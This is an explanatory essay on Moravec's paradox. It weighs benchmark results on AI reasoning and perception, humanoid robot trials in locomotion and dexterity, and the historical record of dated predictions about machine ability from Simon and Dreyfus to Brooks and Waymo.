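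The foundation suspects that models had seen many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. While testing Google's Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct ARC numbers for colours, such as 3 for green, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The Decoder raises a similar doubt about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Machines may therefore beat a test well before they close the gap it was meant to expose.

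The tasks got harder for people while machines were catching up. An average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes people ten times as long as an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, but this means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. Six or more finished many of the games, but a game that eight people in ten fail is not easy. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require solvers to create new ideas, which few people find easy. Chollet's criterion requires tasks that are easy for people, and his foundation seems to be finding them harder to write, at least as abstract puzzles on a screen.

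The foundation calls the gap it measures a moving target that requires new versions as AI improves. New versions will keep revealing gaps for as long as their writers can think of new kinds of task, so we learn little from the existence of another version. How easy the new tasks are for people and how badly machines do at first are more informative. ARC-AGI-3 was harder for people than the earlier versions, but the initial gap between people and machines was also very large.

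### Abilities that children gain early

The ARC tests provide little evidence about perception, because their designers tried to make reasoning the only difficulty. Two other tests are more relevant to Moravec's remark about the perception of a one-year-old. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 abilities with 1,503 questions about images and videos. It groups the abilities by the stage at which children gain them, according to the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of development. The earliest group includes knowing where one object ends and another begins, and knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The middle group includes seeing things from another person's position, and the latest includes understanding what people intend and how tools work.

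Li and colleagues tested 230 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Adults did well at every stage, but the models did significantly worse on the early abilities than on the late ones. Larger models were better at the late abilities, but size helped less with the early ones, and sometimes not at all. When Li and colleagues changed the image feature that determined the right answer, they found that the models, including larger ones, often relied on shortcuts.

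Three members of the team argue in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) that this explains Moravec's paradox in language models. Children learn simple abilities first and build complex ones on top of them, whereas models learn the complex ones from text without that foundation. Luo and colleagues suggest that the missing foundation also explains why small changes to a task can make a model fail. They see nothing in the models' design that would prevent them from learning the simple abilities, and propose generating large amounts of training data based on the kind of simple scenarios psychologists use with children.

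The proposal is reasonable, but the team's own results are evidence against the idea that the late abilities depend on the early ones in machines. Models that did well on a late ability were no more likely to do well on the early abilities that support it in children. The order in which abilities develop in people does not tell us what a machine needs to acquire them, and the same objection applies to Zador's argument that reasoning needs a solid neural foundation.

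A test of an ability that infants have can also require harder skills. To test models for object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, Li and colleagues showed them videos in which someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups. A baby can understand that the ball still exists without being able to follow the right cup or answer a multiple-choice question about it. A model that picks the wrong cup may simply have lost track of the ball. The results show that the models of the time were bad at visual questions that adults find easy, but they are weaker evidence that the models lacked an understanding that every infant has.

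The second test, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026), compares models with children directly. Its 388 questions are based on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. They require spotting small differences, following lines, imagining solid shapes or completing patterns, with as little help from language as possible. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds.

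The gap was largest on tasks where people would naturally use a finger or a pencil. On questions about how lines connect, adults scored 89.5%, Gemini 13.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 31.6%. Chen and colleagues note that models may lose track of a line where it crosses another. They suspected that having to answer in words was part of the problem, so they adapted 280 of the questions for models that can draw their answers on the image. Drawing looked promising for following lines and spotting differences, but the results were unreliable overall.

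Both studies support Moravec's view that perception is hard for machines. They used still images and short videos, and neither required a machine to move anything. But developers have since replaced the models they tested several times. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than nine months, so a result from January 2026 is poor evidence of what models could do in December.

### Humanity's First Exam

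More recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published on 24 November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Other questions involve simple arithmetic, everyday physics, or following an instruction, such as not to use a certain word.

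Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure reliability, meaning how often a system succeeds across repeated tries and small variations of a task. A model that can count the mugs in one picture should also be able to count them in a similar picture, and to do so every time. They therefore arranged the questions in 136 families of four closely related questions. Besides the ordinary success rate on a single try, they used two rules for scoring a family:

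- Under the lenient rule, a model passes if at least one of four attempts is correct.
- Under the strict rule, a model passes only if it gets all four members of the family right.

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. They passed every family under the lenient rule but only 85.8% on average under the strict rule, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. One much weaker model passed nearly every family under the lenient rule but only 18.6% under the strict one.

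The fall from about 97% to 85.8% looks like a separate weakness, but most of it is simple arithmetic. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four in a row right is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

An error rate of 3% therefore implies a strict score of about 89%. The strict rule makes the errors more visible without revealing many new ones. People's scores would fall too. Adults answered 94.1% of the BabyVision questions correctly, so they would pass only about 78% of families of four such questions if their errors were independent. A strict score can show that machines are less reliable than people only if people are scored the same way.

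Small error rates still matter because long jobs consist of many steps. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 100-step job correctly only about 5% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. A person with the same error rate who notices when something looks wrong will finish many more jobs.

### How the questions were chosen

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues asked five models each candidate question four times. They built a family from a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and a failure on the question would look absurd. Humanity's Last Exam, a test made of expert questions, had similarly excluded any question that a leading model could answer, as University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains.

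Because of this selection, the results do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Someone who asked a model 544 ordinary easy questions would probably find fewer mistakes.

The selection was also much less demanding than it sounds, because a question could count as one that a model failed even if models nearly always answered it correctly. Suppose that all five models answer a question correctly 97% of the time. The chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so the question has about a 46% chance of getting into the test.

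This is a big change from the early ARC tests. In March 2026 the best models failed almost everything in ARC-AGI-3, while a question needed only one wrong answer in 20 to be included in Humanity's First Exam. Chollet's criterion is far from met if one failure in 20 makes a task hard for AI, but people might not meet that standard either. Few of the questions in Humanity's First Exam are hard for the best models if a task counts as hard only when machines usually fail it.

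### Ability or reliability

The best models passed every family under the lenient rule, but that rule is too generous to show that they have all the abilities the test requires and use them inconsistently. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question in a family correctly would get at least one of four right 94% of the time. Some questions also have few plausible answers, so a model that says "four" when there are four mugs may have guessed rather than counted.

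The kinds of mistake models make are better evidence. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. That share depends partly on how many visual questions the test contains, but Kelly and colleagues also found that giving models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on text. A model can often catch a careless slip by checking its work, but thinking for longer won't help much if it can't see clearly which mugs are steaming. The remaining errors on text therefore look mostly like a problem of reliability, while some of the errors on images probably reflect a limited ability to see.

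This fits BabyVision's results and is the part of Moravec's view that these tests support best. Even so, a model that gets 96% to 98% of easy questions right, many of them about images, is far from showing the general failure of machine perception that he described in 1988.

All of these tests take place on a screen, where test-writers now have to work hard to find tasks that are easy for people and that the best models usually fail. Such tasks would be easy to find for robots. Tidying an unfamiliar home would be one, since even Figure's robots still often failed. If Chollet's criterion includes physical tasks, machines are still a long way from meeting it, however well they do at puzzles.

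## Movement and handling objects

Robots in 2026 were much better at moving their own bodies than at handling objects. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Its best time a year earlier had been 21.50 seconds. Over the same year the robots' standing high jump record rose from 0.96 to 3.40 metres, according to *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) noted that the robots struggled to hammer nails.

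Moravec placed locomotion and hand-eye coordination together among the high peaks of his landscape, so his picture gives no reason to expect a gap between them. The Stanford computer scientist Karen Liu explains the gap in the Chinese version of the article, Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026). A robot can sprint or do a backflip by following a preset path that fixes the turning force of its motors every thousandth of a second. Using a hammer is harder because a robot hand touches only a small area of the handle, making it hard to apply force.

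The sprint record is also a narrow achievement. Some of the fastest robots had trouble slowing down after the finish line, and some companies entered different robots for running, fighting and handling objects. In Centrum.cz's *Překonal lidský rekord a vzápětí se rozbil*, the researcher Dipam Patel suggests making each robot run the same race ten times to see whether it can repeat a good result. Only one team finished the 4 × 100 metre relay, in which robots must exchange a baton without colliding. That team took more than four minutes, although a single robot had run 400 metres in 38 seconds.

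### Measured results

The same division between moving and handling appears in commercial use. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review that predates Figure's trial in 30 homes, found that robots were delivering food, carrying goods around warehouses and inspecting underwater pipelines for paying customers, while most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory. An error of 10 centimetres that is harmless when a robot crosses a room will make it miss a glass it is reaching for.

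The table gives some of Epoch AI's figures, together with the result of Figure's trial.

| Task | Success rate | Speed or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Picking goods in a warehouse | over 99% | close to human speed |
| Folding towels for commercial customers | 99% passed a quality check | nearly identical items |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | about 95% | four times slower than a worker |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | several times slower than a person |
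| Folding jeans | 75% | at least ten times slower |
| Tidying a room, folding towels or making a bed | 56% | 30 unfamiliar homes |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | no complete attempt | a person did the screwing |

These rates count different things, so the order of the rows is only a rough guide. Picking up one box is a much shorter task than tidying a room. The warehouse robots also have an advantage because companies can arrange the building around them. BMW similarly added safety barriers and partitions when it tried Figure's previous robot in a car factory, according to Market Business News. The robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour.

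Figure's rules for the home trial were strict. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a robot had to put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. When it folded a towel, the four corners had to end up within an inch of each other. Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any run in which a person intervened for safety as a failure. Under such rules a fairly reliable robot can score badly. If a robot has a 96% chance of dealing with each toy, its chance of dealing with all 14 is:

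0.96^14 ≈ 0.56

The 56% success rate means that people could not rely on the robots to tidy a room, although it does not mean that the robots mishandled nearly half of the objects they touched.

A November 2026 test by the company Artificial Analysis shows the contrast between reasoning and handling objects within single models. Nine language models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands, while separate software kept it balanced. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none got any laundry into a washing machine, and that they placed five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without using its fingers. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, had also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3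 with an adapter.

Some of this failure comes from how the models control the robot. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, new control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten, with no change to the model. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a simulated benchmark on which the earlier GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models were better at precise movements but could not cope with tasks that depended on meaning.

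### Why demonstration videos mislead

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, advises readers to ignore demonstration videos. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, that the company may have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't do, and that editing can hide slowness and mistakes. The first problem is easy to underestimate. If a robot succeeds once in ten attempts and the company films 30, the chance of getting at least one good video is:

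1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

A video of a robot may also show the skill of a person helping it remotely. Epoch AI judged from footage of 1X's home robot Neo watering plants that the robot was probably not working on its own. 1X openly offers remote help and lets buyers schedule an expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. Businesses use remote help too. In a laundry business, a robot running a model from Physical Intelligence worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If that figure refers to working time, the robot needs about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift.

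Competitions are better evidence because the organisers choose the tasks and the public sees the failures. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that nine of 12 teams failed to finish a simulated firefighting mission at the Beijing games. In the home event, robots had to tidy objects, handle clothes and return to a task after an interruption. The winner, made by Galbot, worked for more than 20 minutes without human control. But Galbot's founder, Wang He, said that robots learn such tasks from data collected for the purpose, and that their success rate may drop when the objects or surroundings are unfamiliar.

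### Folding a T-shirt

Laundry, a popular example of Moravec's paradox, shows why handling objects is difficult. A robot that takes a T-shirt out of a basket first has to work out where the parts of the shirt are. Six numbers can describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a crumpled shirt can take an enormous number of shapes, and it may be inside out or have a sleeve trapped under another garment. The roboticist David Held, in Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare*, attributes the difficulty to the many creases fabric can form rather than to the fabric itself. Like a person who shakes a shirt to find the sleeves, a robot has to move the cloth to see it, before it knows what it is holding.

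Next the robot has to grasp an edge or corner. It needs to pinch the right number of layers, but its fingers hide the cloth from the camera as it does so. People can feel whether they are holding one layer or two.

A shirt changes shape as a robot folds it. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, notes that lifting one corner moves all the rest. In a common older method, the robot used a camera to find a fixed point on the cloth, then made one large, planned movement. The fold often came out badly because the cloth bent in a way the plan had not allowed for.

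The robot therefore has to notice and correct errors, which Roberts, in *Beyond Spectacle*, considers the hardest part of such tasks. One improvement, a method called AdaFold, divides a fold into many small movements. Each movement has a more predictable effect, and the robot can adjust before the next one.

Newer systems work without a separate plan. Engineers record people steering a robot through a task hundreds of times, then train a network to turn camera images into the next small movement. Because the network receives new images of the cloth as it works, it can respond to a slipped sleeve without having predicted it. Broad training before the specific task also helps. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with this training succeeded in 72% of attempts at two-armed tasks, compared with 44% for a model without it, and the largest differences were on objects that change shape.

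How well robots fold laundry depends on the garment. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. Epoch AI puts its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. That seems high, because the machine averaged about 102 seconds per napkin, which would mean a person takes about a minute, and few people need that long. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded less often with jeans than with T-shirts, and took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Fung says that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to the washing machine to hanging, folding and ironing the clothes.

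### Hands, touch and contact

The first obstacle Newman lists is the hand. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have 27 independent movements, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, but no robot hand combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. The tiny sensors wear out under heavy use.

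Touch matters because contact turns small errors of position into large forces. Suppose that a robot arm pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre between where its hand is and where it is supposed to be. If the robot aims for a point 5 millimetres beneath a table's surface, the hand presses on the table with:

10 newtons per millimetre × 5 millimetres = 50 newtons

A 5-millimetre positioning error can make a robot's hand press on an object with a force equal to the weight of about five kilograms, enough to crack an egg or bend a key. A camera has trouble seeing such an error behind the robot's own fingers, but a fingertip sensor would register the force at once.

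In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticises Figure and Tesla for trying to teach robots manual skills from videos of people, because a video records where the hands go but not what they feel. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

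This is good evidence that touch makes people quick and sure. But the woman did light the match, so it is weaker evidence that a machine without touch can't learn such tasks. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. Many robots can't, so the experiment probably understates what those robots lack.

Failures also cost more in the physical world. A chatbot can try again after a wrong answer, but a robot that drops a plate has broken it. In Artificial Analysis's simulation, seven of the nine models broke a dish that they had been warned was fragile. A heavy robot can also injure someone by falling over. The robot maker Dexterity calculates that a robot performing 300 actions an hour needs each action to be safe 99.9995% of the time to get through a month without an incident. A month of continuous work is 216,000 actions, and even at that level the chance of a month with no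 incident is:

0.999995^216,000 ≈ 34%

For a 99% chance, the robot's rate of unsafe actions could be no higher than about one in 21 million. Simple safeguards, such as keeping people out of the area, reduce the harm an error can do, which is one reason robots were used in warehouses before homes.

### Holson's challenges

The most useful test of Brooks's argument is the set of humanoid robot challenges, mentioned earlier, that his colleague Benjie Holson devised. Holson listed what robots lacked when they learned from human demonstrations: a sense of touch, force feedback at the wrists, fine finger control, and precision better than one to three centimetres. He then chose tasks that would expose these gaps. In IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid robot olympics*, he explains that spraying window cleaner takes one strong finger that moves independently, and that spreading peanut butter takes a grip firm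 enough to scoop with a knife.

Three months after Holson published the challenges, Physical Intelligence reported its attempts at them in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Its robots completed the hardest task in three of the five categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Across the tasks, they succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. The company started with a general model already trained broadly on robot control, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of extra data. A model trained on pictures and text but not on robot control never completed any of the tasks.

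These results count against a strong version of Brooks's view, since a robot without force sensing turned a key. They fit quite well with a weaker version, in which robots without touch can do some delicate tasks, but slowly and with many failures, like the woman with numb fingertips. The robot was about five times slower than a person, and Epoch AI suspects it had trained on the same locks, because it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole.

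The two hardest tasks that the company did not complete were physically impossible for its robot. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. By April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange with its hands, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

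Figure's later trial looks like a more direct answer to Brooks, because Figure did what he had said would not work. Its dataset, Index, contains videos of people's everyday activities and grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 50,000 hours a day. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that robots trained this way completed 237 of 420 attempts. But the three chores in the trial hardly needed touch. Holson had already said that a robot can fold towels by sight, with a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres, and Figure's one-inch tolerance for the corners of a towel falls within that range. The trial shows that video can teach robots to cope with new homes and new objects, but it leaves open whether video can teach them tasks that depend on touch, such as feeling a key catch in a lock.

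### How computer vision stopped being an example

Object recognition, Narayanan's example of a task that stopped illustrating the paradox, improved abruptly. Starting in 2010, researchers competed each year to write programs that sorted photographs from a collection called ImageNet into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At that pace it would have been about 23% in 2012, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a trained neural network with many layers and got 15.3%. The runner-up got 26.2%. By 2015 the best error rate was below 4%, while a person who had practised the task had an error rate of about 5%.

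The winning network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, so it could recognise a cat equally well in a corner or in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima had described such a network in the 1970s, drawing on studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Since then, ImageNet had supplied over a million labelled training photographs, and graphics processors, chips made for video games, had made it possible to do the calculations quickly. Krizhevsky trained the network on two gaming cards in about a week. Within a few years most researchers had given up their hand-written methods for finding lines, shapes and shading.

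The network design, the photographs and the chips were all public by 2011, but the contest scores did not indicate what would happen when someone combined them. Brooks writes that the changes in speech recognition, vision and language stunned most researchers, including him. Slow progress in robot hands so far is therefore only weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

### Whether dexterity will follow the same path

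Robotics in 2026 resembles vision in 2012 in that general models trained on large amounts of varied data have begun to beat systems built for a single task. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and the general model did at least as well on nearly every task. Skills have also begun to carry over from one robot body to another. A Physical Intelligence model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a pair of industrial arms, even though it had no folding data for those arms, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

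Brooks thinks the comparison fails because of a difference in data. People had spent more than a century developing ways to record and transmit sound and pictures, and far longer developing writing. Engineers could feed a network recordings and text that already preserved what matters to listeners, viewers and readers. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch or play it back.

He also argues that the networks succeeded because engineers had built knowledge of human senses into them, for example through convolution. This argument is less convincing, because researchers at Google showed in 2020 that a network without convolution could match the best convolutional ones if it trained on enough pictures. Built-in structure may mostly make up for a shortage of data, in which case a large enough record of touch would make it unnecessary. Someone would still have to collect that record, using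 sensors durable enough for the work.

Robots are also harder to test than vision networks. A vision researcher could run a new network on 100,000 test photographs overnight, and a mistake harmed nobody. Figure's 420 attempts required robots, 30 homes and people to scatter the toys again each time. Simulation helps with running, where the ground is firm and the contacts are simple, but a sleeve sliding over another sleeve is harder to simulate. Better robot hands also have to be manufactured, while anyone could copy an improved vision network the same day.

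Robots therefore seem most likely to improve suddenly at chores they can do by sight with a simple gripper, such as tidying, folding and loading. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% may be the start of such an improvement. Robots will probably take longer to improve at work that depends on feeling small forces, such as plumbing or sewing, because it needs new hardware and new recordings as well as better networks.

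### What the robots show about Moravec's theses

The robot evidence supports Moravec's ordering thesis more than his other two, though in a narrower form than he proposed. Machines have been slow to master household chores, as he expected. But he expected all movement skills to come late, and robots can now outrun people even though they still struggle to use a hammer.

Robots could sprint before they could hammer, which fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation that the oldest skills are the hardest to build. Animals have walked on legs for more than 350 million years, while our ancestors have used stone tools for only about three million, so hammering should have come first. A defender could reply that hammering relies on grasping, which is much older than tools, but grasping with hands is still younger than running.

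This evidence supports the computing-power thesis least. At the Beijing games, some teams steered their robots with gloves that transmitted every movement of a human operator, and the robots still did not drive in every nail. Physical Intelligence's model achieved 80% with T-shirts, about what experienced human operators managed on their first attempts with the same arms. Both groups of operators had the computing power of a human brain, which is as much as Moravec thought a machine would need, but this did not make up for poor hands and missing touch. A faster computer would not have let the operators in Beijing feel the hammer, though computing power does matter for learning from 50,000 hours of new video a day.

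## The record of predictions about machine ability

Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in everyday use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. People have made forecasts with specific dates like this since the 1950s. Some predicted that machines would soon be able to do a particular task and others that they would not, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the two kinds of forecast.

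### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a conference banquet in Pittsburgh, presenting a paper he had written with Allen Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
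- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about computer programs.

Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would become world chess champion took 40 years to come true, if Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov counts. Their prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem came true by 2026 at the latest. People can still argue about the other two predictions, on music and psychological theories, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to approve the music or how to count the theories.

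Simon also told his audience that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which looked back at the lecture, found that machines were still some distance from this. Because Simon gave no date, the passage of time cannot prove the prediction wrong.

Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, made a shorter forecast in 1960. He wrote that three years earlier most people had thought no such program would exist by 1960, and that hardly any expert now disputed that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. One sceptical claim had proved wrong, and he expected the next to prove wrong too. The Riemann hypothesis is a problem in number theory, so machines have now done what he expected, but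 they may have been as much as 63 years late.

### Dreyfus on chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected these forecasts to attack them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with few useful results. The chess program written by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

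Dreyfus reported that one program had lost to a ten-year-old. In the popular version of this story, told for example in *MacHack Attack*, he asserted that no program could beat a ten-year-old.

In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game above his line about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the line was a statement of fact, not a prediction. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known a strong program was about to appear.

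Dreyfus was right about that one sentence, which concerned the programs of 1965, but in the same paper he also made a claim about the future. He divided intelligent activity into four areas. In his view, digital computers could handle the first two, simple association (such as looking up words in a dictionary) and simple formal tasks (such as tic-tac-toe and checkers). They could handle the third, complex formal tasks such as chess and Go, only to a small extent. They could not handle the fourth, which covered everyday language and the recognition of varied patterns. He argued that significant progress in the third and fourth areas would need a completely different kind of computer, and that the only existing example was the brain.

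Dreyfus illustrated his argument with the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. Nobody can list everything that might matter. A machine that tried to check every possibility would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus thought that people avoid the problem by keeping such possibilities at the fringe of consciousness without examining each one.

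Papert replied that people also miss decisive facts, so the example shows only that machines can't be infallible. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem was unsolvable whenever one method failed, and of ignoring the size of the computer. A machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity of those of the 1960s might succeed where they had failed.

He also argued that Greenblatt's chess program posed a dilemma for Dreyfus. If the program was a significant development, it counted against Dreyfus's theory. If it was not significant because it played only good tournament chess, then the theory did not rule out machines with ordinary human ability, and researchers were not deluded to pursue them.

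Papert was right about chess. Deep Blue played by search, which Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines: The Search for Artificial Intelligence* describes as souped-up trial and error, and it did so without a fringe of consciousness. Digital computers later succeeded at Go and everyday language too, so Dreyfus's claim about the hardware was wrong in every area where he made it.

Dreyfus's account of why programmers were stuck has held up better. He observed that people learn language and pattern recognition from examples, without following explicit rules, and that trying to write the rules down leads to an endless list. Nobody ever wrote them down, and machines improved at both tasks when engineers trained networks on examples instead. Dreyfus also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer whose parts do not carry out simple, easily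 described functions. This describes a trained network fairly well, except that the network is a program running on an ordinary computer. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he later wrote with his brother Stuart, describes the history of the field as a contest between two visions (Dreyfus and Dreyfus).

Critics of AI have recently begun citing Dreyfus again. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how they present him as a prophet whose career suffered because he was right. He was right that Simon's ten-year timeline was far too short, and about the limits of hand-written rules. Neither point helps critics of language models much, since those models succeeded where the rules had failed.

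### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane placed tasks on a spectrum, with the straightforward application of rules at one end and driving near the other. So many factors affect a left turn across oncoming traffic that they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for it. Six years later, Google announced that it had cars driving themselves on public roads.

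Levy and Murnane, like Dreyfus, assumed that a programmer would have to supply the rules. Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox, and machines that learn from examples can avoid it.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and was operating in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Earlier that year, it passed 500,000 paid rides a week, double the figure a year before, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

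The company also compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo (2026) counted 841 fewer crashes with injuries than people would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly:

841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026 expected crashes, and 1,026 − 841 = 185 actual ones

The analysis covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends partly on which human drivers are used for comparison, but the gap is large enough to remain after a good deal of adjustment.

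Whether this refutes the claim that machines cannot drive depends on what counts as driving. The cars drive only in mapped areas. Waymo took its cars off all US freeways after a number of incidents, except for tests with trained specialists, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. The cars also still get help from people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm what to do. A backlog of requests built up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Levy and Murnane's left turn is no longer a good example of a task beyond machines, although no company yet offers a car that can replace a human driver everywhere.

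People who expected driverless cars soon have a worse record than the sceptics. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that senior executives made by 2017. Eighteen of the predicted dates had passed by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of the 20 forecasts had come true.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his own list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He says they have held up pretty well, although he was a little too optimistic overall.

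A "no earlier than" prediction still counts as correct if the event happens decades after the given date, so both halves of that verdict can be true. Brooks now considers his predictions for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong". A long run of correct predictions of this kind therefore shows that progress was slow, but not that Brooks knew how slow it would be.

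His most interesting prediction was that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major US city before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not accept that he was wrong, because remote workers help the cars and the cars often stop somewhere other than where the passenger asked. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing".

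His treatment of another prediction makes this harder to defend. In 2018 he said that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In a later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks), he decided to count services with remote helpers after all, because he was confident he would still be right. He probably will be, since Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities in 2027 to prove him wrong. But if he accepts remote helpers for the 50 cities, he can't reject the one city because of them, so his only remaining complaint is about where the cars stop.

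The two driving predictions also differ in that one is about what a machine can do and the other is about how far a business has spread. Brooks argues that people often confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment, and his own results illustrate the difference. He expected the ability to arrive much later than it did, but he was right that ten cities would not have it before 2025.

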